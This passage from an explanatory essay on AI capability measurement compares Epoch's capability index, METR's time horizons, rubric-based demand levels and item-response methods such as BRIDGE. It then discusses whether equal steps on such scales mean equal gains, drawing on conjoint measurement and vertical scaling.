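Ho and colleagues first checked that the rankings matched people's experience of using the models, which is weak evidence because people rarely dispute the order of well-known models. A better check is how closely the formula reproduces individual scores. It explained an average of 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40.

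The formula's errors differ by developer. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for images.

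They also looked for signs that developers train for the benchmarks they advertise. They fitted the index separately to benchmarks that at least one major developer had reported and to benchmarks that none had. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, equal to between two and three months of progress at the paper's estimated rate. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large, so the result was not statistically significant. This does not rule out such training, because the comparison used only 19 benchmarks and a developer can train for a benchmark without reporting the result.

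A capability of 2.65 means little by itself, so Ho and colleagues related it to METR's time horizon. They took the models for which METR had published a horizon, fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of them, and used the rest as a held-out test. Capability explained 85% of the variation in log horizon. Single benchmarks usually did worse, with a median of 62% for the 18 that had enough data. FrontierMath reached 97%, but on only about ten models. With C for capability, the map gives the horizon in minutes as

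$$\text{time horizon} = e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

This gives about 3 hours for GPT-5, compared with METR's figure of about 2 hours 17 minutes. The agreement is reassuring, but some correlation was almost certain because both measures rise over time and draw heavily on coding and technical reasoning.

### Three years along the line

The best models gained 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The result was much the same when Ho and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks and refitted the index 100 times.

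The paper's text gives the doubling time of the time horizon under this trend as about 5 months, while a footnote gives about 4. The footnote is correct, since a gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by *e* to the power 3.69 × 0.55, or about 7.6, which is one doubling every 4.1 months. A doubling time of 5 months would need a trend of 0.45 units a year, the bottom of the confidence interval.

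Ho and colleagues extend the trend by three years and forecast a capability of about 4.4 units by October 2028 and a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These figures are not quite consistent. The text adds 1.65 units, which would raise GPT-5's score to 4.3, while a chart caption adds 1.8. Using the map to convert the slowest and fastest trends in the confidence interval to time horizons gives 2.6 and 30 weeks only if a week has 168 hours. In 168-hour weeks, the central trend gives 8 weeks, about half the forecast of 17.

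METR's hours are hours of work, so a 40-hour week is the more natural unit. The central forecast is then about 1,330 hours, or 33 working weeks, with an interval of 11 to 125 weeks.

That wide interval covers only the uncertainty in the trend. It leaves out the scatter around the map and the chance that the map bends between the few hours that models could then manage and the hundreds or thousands in the forecast. The forecast also depends on the starting date. Ho and colleagues used models from 2023 onwards because earlier results are sparse. When they included earlier models, the trend fell to 0.42 units a year and the forecast to about 3.8 units, which the map converts to about 210 hours, or five working weeks.

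The capability trend has held up so far. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 166 on the public index in September 2026, 16 points above GPT-5, which came out 13 months earlier. At about 24 index points per capability unit, the paper's trend would have predicted a gain of about 14 points. The trend's rate is an average over slower progress before 2024 and faster progress afterwards. This comparison tests only the forecast in capability units, not whether the conversion to hours still works.

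### What "equally impressive" means

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so in theory "a 10 point jump should be equally 'impressive'" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. In the formula, a 10-point gain multiplies a model's odds on a given benchmark by the same factor wherever the model starts. That factor is about 8 for ARC-AGI and 2.2 for WeirdML.

The jumps from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150 are equal because they have the same effect on equally well-matched tests. Going from 140 to 150 raises the expected score on ARC-AGI from 25% to 72%. Going from 100 to 110 raises it only from 0.007% to 0.06%, a change too small to detect. But on an easier benchmark, with a difficulty of 105.4 and the same slope as ARC-AGI, the lower jump would also raise the expected score from 25% to 72%.

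Epoch adds that other things people care about need not increase linearly with index scores. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so the same gain in points meant a larger gain in hours at higher scores.

In the example with three models, the equal spacing of A, B and C, at 0, 2 and 4, comes from the link function, which here is the logistic curve. If the link is instead a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and the two benchmarks' slopes are kept equal, the step from A to B is 38 percentage points and the step from B to C is 46, about 21% bigger. If the models came out a year apart, progress would be steady with the logistic curve and accelerating with the straight line.

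Ho and colleagues tried this clipped straight line on their real data. It fitted about as well as the logistic curve, explaining 86.8% of the variance compared with 86.4%, and the two were similarly good at predicting scores left out of the fit. The data therefore give little reason to prefer either curve, although the choice can affect the spacing on the capability scale. The fit uses no release dates, so it does not assume a straight trend over time, but whether the trend comes out straight depends partly on the choice of curve.

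Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, found the same dependence when he compared six models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. If MMLU-Pro differs from MMLU only in being harder, every model's score should fall by the same amount on the right scale, and a line through the six pairs of scores should have a slope of 1.

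| Scale for the scores | Slope of MMLU-Pro against MMLU |
|---|---|
| Log odds (the logistic link) | 0.98 |
| Probit (a similar curve, based on the normal distribution) | 1.04 |
| Plain percentages | 1.31 |
| Logarithm of the percentage | 1.98 |

Costa doesn't treat the top two rows as support for the logistic curve, although they look like it. MMLU-Pro also changed the questions, the number of answer options and the amount of reasoning required, so there is no reason to expect a slope of exactly 1. With six models, the comparison could reliably detect only departures of about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% departure would take about 23 models as noisy and as spread out as these six.

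### The case for more than one axis

Epoch has always described the single number as a simplification, and its separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering can rank models differently. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the general index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra also scored a record 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 beat it in software engineering, 167 to 164, so the general index would mislead someone choosing between them to write code.

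The general score also depends on which benchmarks exist and how their makers grouped the questions. Splitting a benchmark into two equally difficult halves gives it about double the weight in the index, even though no model has answered any new questions. Benchmarks with steeper slopes also count for more. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that an item response model can give two models with the same accuracy different abilities, depending on which questions they get wrong. If two models had only ARC-AGI and WeirdML scores, one with 60% and 40% would come out about 2 points above one with those scores reversed on Epoch's scale, because ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. This weighting is a fault if capability means average success, but not if it means the quantity in the formula.

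A single capability scale fails most clearly when it includes people as well as AI models. Most people score nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A scale that gives each benchmark a single difficulty can't reproduce both patterns. A Bayesian reworking of the index from the summer of 2026 therefore gave each test-taker four abilities, and gave each benchmark weights for how much it draws on each ability. Judging by the benchmarks that define them, the four abilities correspond to abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests.

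The best models ranked above every group of people, including committees of experts, on scientific knowledge, but between average people and experts on abstract reasoning. The four-axis version also predicted left-out scores far better than a single axis did. Part of that advantage presumably comes from including people, whose scores a single axis was bound to get wrong, so it would probably be smaller for comparisons among AI models alone.

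More axes need more assumptions. With one axis, an analyst has to fix only a zero and a unit, but several axes can also be mixed together in different ways that fit the scores about equally well. The data filled only 6% of the possible combinations, and without further assumptions repeated runs produced different axes. The runs agreed only after the analysts required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every axis and assumed that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently, mostly on long practical tasks, so the forecast dates for AI to overtake those groups moved by months or years.

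Ho and colleagues also suggest fitting the model to answers on individual questions instead of benchmark averages. Splitting a benchmark in two would then no longer change its weight. Epoch did this for mathematics in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), again setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A point on the mathematics index is a different unit from a point on the general one, despite the shared anchors, because the gap between the two models in mathematics need not equal their gap in general capability.

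Question-level data also bring statistical problems. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of estimating the item response model on simulated test results. The simulations covered 18,000 conditions, with question difficulties and AI model abilities based on six real benchmarks. The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle them sometimes gave unreliable rankings and question estimates when there were few AI models or when the models' abilities were not normally distributed.

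The general index avoids part of this problem because it has several times as many models as benchmarks, whereas MMLU alone has about 16,000 questions. But it also relies on a limited set of models, often from the same few families, and many of its benchmarks have results for only a few of those models.

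## Difficulty rated from task content or inferred from models' answers

Timing people is slow and expensive, and a score pooled from benchmarks can't be interpreted in human terms until someone converts it. Researchers have tried two other ways to measure task difficulty. In one, a language model reads each task and rates what it requires. In the other, statisticians infer a task's difficulty from which AI models solve it, then convert it to human hours.

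### Eighteen rubrics

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 rubrics in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, each for one kind of demand. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge, from natural science to everyday life. The other two cover how unusual a task is and its "volume", which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs. Volume has its own rubric because ten easy sums, marked as a single question that is right only if every sum is, are harder to get right than one sum but take no more skill with numbers. Human time, which is METR's whole measure of difficulty, is one of the 18 demands here.

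Each rubric describes levels from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high), with three example tasks per level. OpenAI's GPT-4o receives one rubric and one task, with instructions to reason step by step and then rate the task with a whole number from 0 to 5. This rating is the task's demand level on that rubric. Zhou and colleagues applied this method to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing about 290,000 ratings.

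One of their examples is a logic puzzle. Every A is a B, some Bs are Cs, no C is a D, and every D is an E. The test-taker has to say what follows about As and Es. The answer is nothing, because it's possible that all the As are Es and also possible that none are. They suggest level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for modelling other minds, since nobody in the puzzle believes or wants anything. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look. That might be level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. Each question also gets a nineteenth number for how hard it is to guess. If the puzzle came with four possible answers, this number would be 75%, because a random guess is wrong three times in four.

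To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 50 questions on each rubric, three per question. They settled their larger disagreements in discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect and random ratings give about 0. Researchers usually regard 0.7 as good, but the index is lenient. By its usual formula, two raters who differed by exactly one level on every question would score about 0.83.

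### Reading off an ability profile

To find a model's ability on one rubric, Zhou and colleagues plot its success rate at each demand level and fit a logistic curve. The ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this is 4.3 in natural science. At each level, they keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher, because a model could fail a level-4 science question that also needs level-5 logic for lack of logic rather than science. For natural science, this leaves 3,785 questions. They keep ties, so a question rated 4 for both science and logic counts towards both curves, and weak logic can still lower a model's science score.

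Doing this for all 18 rubrics gives the model's ability profile. Unlike an ECI score, the profile does not depend on how other AI models perform, so new releases don't change it. It also depends less on the mix of questions than an average score does. Adding 500 copies of the level-5 science questions would cut Llama's accuracy from 62% to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

The profile is weakest at the top of the scale. Level 5+ covers everything from 5 upwards, the 20 benchmarks contain few good questions at that level, and the best models still solve many of them. To make every success curve fall at high difficulty, Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point with zero success at level 20 and give it half the weight in the fit. Ability estimates above 5 therefore depend partly on where they put that point.

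### Predicting success on unseen tasks

Zhou and colleagues train a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose answers are combined) for each of 15 AI models. Each forest uses a question's 19 numbers to estimate the chance that the model will answer correctly. As baselines, they use a random forest that gets a numerical summary of the question's words and a small Llama model fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text.

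The table gives the chance that each method ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong. The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. Predicting the model's average accuracy for every question would score 0.50.

| What the training data left out | Demand levels | Summary of words | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
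| Whole tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On new benchmarks, the probabilities from demand levels were also off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 11 to 12 for the baselines. The advantage almost disappears for the strongest of the 15 models, OpenAI's o1, where demand levels score 0.710 and the fine-tuned Llama 0.704. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker predictions for strong models partly to a shortage of very hard questions. This shortage matters for forecasting because forecasts are mostly about the strongest models.

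### Is level 4 twice level 2?

Zhou and colleagues call their levels a ratio scale. Zero means no demand, and they intend level 6 to mean twice the demand of level 3. The good predictions don't support this, because a random forest uses little more than the order of the levels. It splits the data by whether a level is above or below a cut-off, so relabelling levels 1 to 5 as 1, 10, 11, 50 and 1,000 would leave its predictions practically unchanged.

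They explain "twice the demand" by saying that the logarithm of the odds of success halves when the level doubles. But on the logistic curves they fit, the log odds fall by the same amount with each level. For an ability of 4.3 and a slope of 1, the log odds are 3.3 at level 1, 2.3 at level 2 and 0.3 at level 4, whereas repeated halving would give 3.3, 1.65 and 0.83. Halving would also never bring the log odds to zero, which they must reach when demand equals ability.

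A more promising argument starts from the knowledge rubrics, whose levels run roughly from primary school to graduate school. Zhou and colleagues concluded from education statistics that about one person in 10 to the power (*l* − 1) can answer a question at level *l*. They then adopted this as a rule of thumb for every rubric, so about one person in 10 should manage level 2 and one in 1,000 level 4.

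If the rule held, each step up would make success ten times rarer, so every step would mean the same thing. But the zero would still be arbitrary. Everyone succeeds at level 1, so at level 0 the formula would require ten times as many people to succeed as exist. If we renumbered the levels so that the one everyone can manage was 0, the puzzle would move from level 4 to 3 and a level-2 question would move to 1, making the puzzle's level three times the question's instead of twice. The rule therefore supports an interval scale at best.

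The rating is also a guess about people, since Zhou and colleagues did not give their 16,108 questions to a sample of the world's population. The estimate that one person in 1,000 would solve the logic puzzle looks far too low, because anyone who guesses "nothing" is right.

### Checking the levels against people

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tested the rule of thumb on questions for which they knew what share of people had answered correctly. They took the questions from five sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, the ICAR reasoning tests and the UK Biobank health study, and rated them with the same rubrics, which several of the researchers had co-written. None of the samples represents the world's population. PISA, for example, tests only 15-year-olds.

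Statisticians often correct such samples by post-stratification, measuring each subgroup separately and weighting its result by its share of the population. This doesn't work if the sample leaves out whole groups, such as everyone over 15. Romero and colleagues instead use a language model to estimate the worldwide success rate from the question and answer, the sample's success rate, and descriptions of the sample and the world's population. The estimate has to account for differences such as age, schooling, forgetting and language.

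No test has sampled the whole world, so the correction could be checked only on a smaller jump, from one subgroup to everyone who took the same test. On ICAR, the best language model's estimates were off by 3 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for the subgroup's unadjusted rate. On TIMSS, which covers many countries, the errors were 12 to 16 points, and the estimates had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.7 with the true rates, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted subgroup rates. The correction therefore made the ranking of TIMSS questions worse, which is a bad sign for extending it to the whole world.

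Romero and colleagues then convert each estimated worldwide success rate *p* into a level:

$$L = -\log_{10}\left(\frac{p}{\sqrt{10}}\right)$$

A question that 5% of people could answer gets a level of 1.8. For each group of rubrics, a straight line is fitted to the average of these levels at each rated level. The line's slope gives a base, the factor by which success becomes rarer with each step up in rated level. By the rule of thumb, every base should be 10.

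| Demand | Estimated base | How much rarer success becomes from level 1 to level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | about 33,000 times |
| Attention | 17 | about 4,900 times |
| Rule of thumb | 10 | 1,000 times |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.7 | about 300 times |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | about 130 times |
| Comprehension and expression, spatial reasoning | about 1 | hardly at all |

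For modelling other minds, the slope was negative, so questions rated as harder seemed easier for people. Romero and colleagues attribute this to the small number of questions at levels 3 and 4. If the other bases are even roughly right, a model with an ability of 4 in both attention and comprehension is much further ahead of most people in attention than in comprehension.

The low bases may partly reflect guessing. The ICAR and UK Biobank questions are multiple choice, and if a quarter of people can guess the answer, the formula can't give a level above 1.1, however hard the question is. This cap makes the line too flat. Fitting a single straight line to each group also treats the steps within a rubric as equal, so the bases can't show whether the step from 1 to 2 is the same size as the step from 3 to 4.

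A scale based on people also has a ceiling. By the rule of thumb, one person in 10 billion could answer a level-11 question, but fewer than 10 billion people are alive. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics for harder tasks, with levels from 5 to 10+.

### Difficulty from the models' own results

In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) infer difficulty from models' results, without reading the tasks. They fit the two-parameter item response model to results on METR's original 170 tasks and four other benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions), GDPval (professional work from 44 occupations) and Cybench (hacking contests). About half of the possible pairs of model and task have a result. The fit gives each task a difficulty *b*, in the same arbitrary units as the models' abilities.

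METR's human times turn those units into hours. Liu and colleagues fit a straight line between each METR task's difficulty and the logarithm of its human time *h*:

$$\ln h = 0.82\,b + \text{constant}$$

Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the human time by 2.26, so a task four units harder takes people about 26 times as long. Difficulty accounts for 81% of the variation in log time, although the wide range of task lengths raises that figure, as it does for METR's fit. Liu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for this linear relationship, but the fit is better evidence because the theory assumes that capability grows exponentially, which they later report as a finding.

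They tested the conversion on two benchmarks whose human times they had not used to make it. The makers of SWE-bench Verified had sorted its tasks into four time ranges, from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours, and the typical estimate rose from each range to the next. On Cybench, 92.3% of the estimates were between half and twice the time of the first person or team to solve the task, yet the estimates explained only 45% of the variation in those times. Both figures could be right if most tasks took similar amounts of time, because even small errors would then be large compared with the differences between tasks.

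Liu and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to estimate the times from the task descriptions. On Cybench, those estimates put the tasks in roughly the right order but were consistently too long.

Liu and colleagues estimate the trend by taking the best model from each two-month period and converting its ability to hours. The 50% time horizon doubles about every 6 months, close to the 7 months that Kwa and colleagues first reported. It reaches about 2 hours with Claude Opus 4.5, near the bottom of METR's interval for that model. At an 80% success rate, the best models reach about 40 minutes overall but only 20 minutes on GDPval, where slopes are much shallower than on METR's tasks.

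The agreement on the trend is only partly the independent validation that Liu and colleagues describe, because every hour in their forecast comes from METR's timings. Their data include no results on METR's tasks for models released after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. They connect newer models to those tasks only through six older models that were also tested on SWE-bench Verified. For Claude Opus 4.5, the data include only results on SWE-bench Verified, so its 2-hour horizon is estimated from software repairs. The study does add evidence that newer models' results on other benchmarks fit a similar rate of growth.

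### What would distort each scale

Suppose developers train their next models on thousands of logic puzzles like the one about As and Es. The puzzle's demand level stays at 4 because its wording hasn't changed, and the share of people who can solve it stays the same. The models' measured logical ability rises, even if they reason no better about anything else. The rubric for unusual tasks is meant to detect this kind of familiarity, but GPT-4o's ratings can only be based on guesses about what another company's model saw in training. In BRIDGE, the puzzle's estimated difficulty falls because more of the models in the data solve it. Its estimated human time also falls, although people take as long to solve it as before.

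Grading errors can also distort difficulty inferred from models' answers. If an automatic grader rejects correct answers, BRIDGE rates the task as difficult and estimates that humans need a long time to complete it. The task's demand levels don't change, because they are rated from its content. Liu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro grade the GDPval work, including its own. If it gave higher grades to work in its own style, that would raise its estimated ability and make the tasks it passed look easier.

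Demand levels depend on the people who wrote the rubrics and on the model that applies them. In the supplement to the version *Nature* published in 2026, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that every such list of abilities reflects a culture. GPT-4o applies the rubrics, and replacing it with a stricter rater could change every ability score even if the models being scored stayed the same. Levels based on how much of the world's population can answer a question would also change if better schooling enabled more people to answer it.

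The hardest tasks matter most to a forecaster, but BRIDGE can't place them on its difficulty scale. Liu and colleagues dropped the Cybench tasks that no model had solved, because a task that every model fails could be slightly or far too hard for the best model. GPT-4o can rate such a task as soon as someone writes it, but the highest rating it can give is 5+.

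## Whether equal steps on a capability scale mean equal gains

METR's time horizon and Epoch's index rank the leading AI models in much the same order, but the index rises fairly steadily while the horizon in hours curves steeply upwards. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis argues that the two graphs show essentially the same picture with the vertical axis stretched differently, and that nobody knows on which axis, if either, equal steps mean equal gains in capability. If he is right, the shape of a graph alone can't show whether AI progress is speeding up or stalling.

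### From a score to what people care about

Lewis considers the two translations described earlier, from a test score to the trait it measures and from that trait to what people care about. The sizes of gaps between scores carry over to what people care about only if both translations are close to laws of nature, as they are in sprinting. Someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, because the time is almost a direct measure of speed.

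Football is a more typical case. Running speed matters there too, but Zinedine Zidane did not run ten times faster than an ordinary professional, and a player who doubled his speed would not become twice as good at football. It is doubtful whether doubling even has a clear meaning for ball control. People can also disagree about the size of the gap, because the greatest players are slightly better than other professionals by physical skill and many times better by titles and earnings.

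AI tasks have the same problem. An autopilot that makes the right control decision 99% of the time is useless, so most of the value may come from the last fraction of a percentage point. For scientific breakthroughs, most of the value may come from the first point, because a system that made one on 1% of its attempts would already be extraordinary. Even a flawless benchmark, with tasks ranging from trivial to impossible, would not measure how much a ten-point gain is worth.

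Traditional IQ tests rank people, and psychologists convert the ranks into positions on a bell curve with an average of 100. The steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 count as equal because psychologists chose that curve. Similarly, the link function determines which steps count as equal in Epoch's index.

### When data can support equal steps

The Rasch model, in which every question has the same slope, is the most direct way to get equal steps, because a comparison between two test-takers doesn't depend on which questions they answered. Researchers in Rasch's tradition require a test to have this invariance. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) explains that when students' answers don't fit the model, these researchers change the questions rather than the model.

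Epoch could in principle do the same by discarding benchmarks until the rest had equal slopes. Lewis accepts that the resulting scale might have real intervals, but they would be intervals in the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly. How those odds translate to ability at mathematics or programming would be as uncertain as before.

Unequal slopes make results hard to interpret because a steeper slope can have the same effect as a wider gap in ability. For example, the better player wins at tennis more reliably than the better team wins at football. Tennis results may depend more strongly on small differences in ability, or the gaps between top tennis players may be wider. Match results alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

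The theory of additive conjoint measurement provides a way to test whether gaps on a scale are comparable without assuming a logistic curve. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published it in 1964, and Perrier suggests it as one way to build scales for AI. It applies when two things jointly determine a result, as a model's ability and a task's easiness determine how often the model succeeds. The test is whether one number for each model, added to one number for each task, can reproduce the order of all the results.

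| | Easy task | Medium task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70% | 50% | 20% |
| Model 2 | 85% | 60% | 40% |
| Model 3 | 95% | 80% | 65% |

The models must come in the same order on every task, and the tasks in the same order for every model. This table passes. It must also satisfy a condition called double cancellation. Model 1 does better on the medium task (50%) than model 2 does on the hard one (40%). Model 2 does better on the easy task (85%) than model 3 does on the medium one (80%). With *a* for ability and *e* for easiness, these facts become

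$$a_1 + e_{\text{medium}} > a_2 + e_{\text{hard}}$$

$$a_2 + e_{\text{easy}} > a_3 + e_{\text{medium}}$$

Adding the two lines and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves

$$a_1 + e_{\text{easy}} > a_3 + e_{\text{hard}}$$

So model 1 must score higher on the easy task than model 3 does on the hard one, and it does (70% against 65%). If model 3 had scored 75% on the hard task, every row and column would still be in order, but this comparison would fail. No set of abilities and difficulties could then reproduce the table, whatever link function the tasks shared.

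The original table also shows which gain in ability is larger. Model 3 does better on the hard task (65%) than model 2 does on the medium one (60%), so the gain from model 2 to model 3 is larger than the increase in difficulty from the medium task to the hard one. Model 1 does better on the medium task (50%) than model 2 does on the hard one (40%), so that increase in difficulty is larger than the gain from model 1 to model 2. The gain from model 2 to model 3 is therefore the larger of the two.

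With many more models and tasks, and some further technical conditions, such comparisons determine the abilities except for the choice of zero and unit. Adding abilities is still a convention, since one could multiply strengths instead. But either way, the second gain makes up for more extra difficulty than the first.

Epoch's index fails the first condition. On its fitted curves, a model with a capability of 140 does better on WeirdML than on ARC-AGI, but a model at 150 does worse on WeirdML, so which benchmark is harder depends on the model's capability. METR's scale comes closer to meeting the condition, since a single slope for all AI models predicted left-out results best. With one slope, doubling a model's horizon always offsets doubling the task's length, at least on average.

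If every task's curve can have its own shape, a weaker theory developed by the political scientist Robert Mokken can still apply. It requires only that more able test-takers do better on every task, though a stricter version also requires that the curves never cross. *Zipbench* (2026) reports this pattern for 20 language models on four benchmarks, with a single order of difficulty fitting models of widely differing ability. This is good evidence for a ranking, but any change to the scale's numbers that kept their order would fit the data equally well.

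Even a ranking can depend on a small share of faulty questions. In *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) report that DeepSeek-R1 rose from ninth to second among 11 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after about 8.8% of the questions were removed as faulty. But removing that many questions could raise the model's score from 80.9% to at most 88.7%, and they report 94.6%, so either answers were also regraded or one of the numbers is wrong.

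The psychologist Joel Michell criticized his whole field for assuming that mental traits are quantities. He argued that whether they are is an empirical question, which psychologists skip by fitting models that presuppose the answer. Conjoint measurement has given them a way to test the assumption since 1964, but they have seldom used it.

Michell's most awkward case for item response models is a test made of perfect questions, where everyone above a question's threshold always gets it right and everyone below always gets it wrong. Someone who passes ten questions is then more able than someone who passes nine, but the results don't show how far apart the ten thresholds are. An item response model estimates those distances from lucky successes and unlucky failures, so as the questions get closer to perfect, it eventually lacks the data to estimate them.

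Lewis's partial reply is that a question with a sharp threshold reveals less about a test-taker than one on which the chance of success rises smoothly, so the "perfect" test may not be the better one. This argument works only if the randomness comes from ability itself rather than from noise such as ambiguous wording. AI models are uncomfortably close to Michell's case, because a model's repeated attempts at the same METR task usually all succeed or all fail. The smooth curve therefore comes largely from the mixture of tasks at each length.

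### The precedent of school tests

Schools faced a similar problem long before AI researchers did. No single test suits both a 7-year-old and a 12-year-old, so testers follow children's progress by joining the tests for successive years into one scale, a method called vertical scaling. Neighbouring tests can share some questions, which link them much as shared models link benchmarks in Epoch's index.

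Suppose a typical pupil's odds of success on the shared questions double between Year 3 and Year 4, then triple on the next set between Year 4 and Year 5. If all the questions have a slope of 1, the gains are 0.69 and 1.10 units (the natural logarithms of 2 and 3), and learning is accelerating. If the later set instead has slopes of about 1.6, both gains are 0.69 and learning is steady. Year 4 pupils answer both sets, so their results can reveal the slopes, but only if the curves for all the questions have the same basic shape. The later questions must also test the same skill, which is doubtful if fractions have replaced counting.

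According to Lewis, some methods of vertical scaling make children's progress appear to speed up through school and others make it appear to stall, with little evidence to decide between them. Epoch has much less data. A bank of school questions may have hundreds of items, each tried on thousands of pupils, whereas the index covers about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and a typical model has taken only a minority of the benchmarks. Benchmark makers also design tests to separate the models available at the time, so a change in the tests can look like a change in the models. Lewis suspects that this explains part of the apparent speed-up in 2024.

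### Hours or the logarithm of hours

Lewis argues that METR's horizon has these problems too, even though it has a natural unit. METR puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719 minutes. If every additional hour were an equal gain in capability, the 426-minute increase between them would be a larger gain than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

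Those two models are an extreme case, and their estimates have wide margins of error. On the 80% horizon, the step between them is only about 40% as large as all earlier progress. But later steps are much larger than earlier ones on any exponential trend, because each doubling adds as much as everything before it. Lewis calculates that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be about 30 times the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Discounting all the hours by a fixed percentage, to allow for METR's tidy tasks, would not change these ratios, because every gap would shrink in the same proportion.

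Taking logarithms removes the oddity. The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is then 1.3 doublings, compared with about 8 from a one-minute horizon to Opus 4.5. Lewis also offers a reason to prefer logarithms, which has to do with people rather than AI. He suggests that the time a person needs grows exponentially with the gap between the task's difficulty and the person's ability:

$$\text{time} = 10^{\,\text{difficulty} - \text{ability}}$$

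Any task takes ten times as long if it is one unit harder or if the person doing it has one unit less ability. A doctoral student in mathematics might answer an exam question in an hour that would take someone else weeks with a textbook, but few people would conclude that the student has hundreds of times the other person's mathematical ability. On this view, the models' time horizon grows exponentially because human working time rises exponentially with difficulty, and the models' ability may be growing steadily.

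Studies of people's response times give this some support. In tasks ranging from split-second reactions to untimed online tests, the logarithms of response times tend to follow a bell curve, and a common statistical model assumes that differences in ability multiply the time taken. METR's contractors likewise took several times as long as maintainers on the same repairs. But this evidence doesn't show that each unit of difficulty means the same multiple, because the formula measures difficulty only by the logarithm of time.

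The models' raw scores support the same conclusion. Each doubling of the horizon is associated with a score about 6 percentage points higher on METR's tasks, so a model that solves 70% of them has about ten times the horizon of one that solves 50%. Few people would say that a programmer who solves 70% is ten times better than one who solves 50%. This pattern depends partly on METR's choice of tasks, whose lengths are spread fairly evenly on a log scale, so each doubling brings a similar number of new tasks within reach.

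Log time also has problems as a measure of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that two-minute and half-hour tasks are about equally hard for AI models, even though those lengths are almost four doublings apart. Lewis also concedes that intuition may be unreliable. Eyes and ears respond roughly to the logarithm of brightness and loudness, and people may sense ability in the same way. If so, steady gains on a mathematics test really would be exponential gains in ability.

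### Time and money as the units that matter

People who measure capability in hours of task length can defend the scale without assuming that it measures an underlying ability. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long might be twice as useful. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* exempts natural units of this kind from its criticism, including time horizons, the profits of AI agents, and how much faster people work with AI than without it.

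So far, usefulness has not closely tracked time horizons. The best horizons rose from about 1 hour in early 2025 to about 5 hours by the end of that year, while results from METR's studies of software engineers ranged from a 20% loss of productivity to a 20% gain, with many caveats. Yet a few engineers told Lewis that they no longer write code by hand, a change that produced no visible bend in the horizon trend.

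Lewis thinks money is the least bad measure. The price customers will pay for a better model shows how much the improvement is worth to them, but not how much more capable the model is. Economic measures are also easier to interpret, since it is clearer why a doubling of unemployment would matter than why a score of 300 on Epoch's index would. But economic figures lag behind capability, and subsidised prices or AI companies' investments in one another can inflate them. Using a natural unit such as dollars also doesn't make a trend safe to extend. One reader of Lewis's essay pointed out that if Anthropic's revenue continued on its recent trend, it would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

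### What a conventional unit can still do

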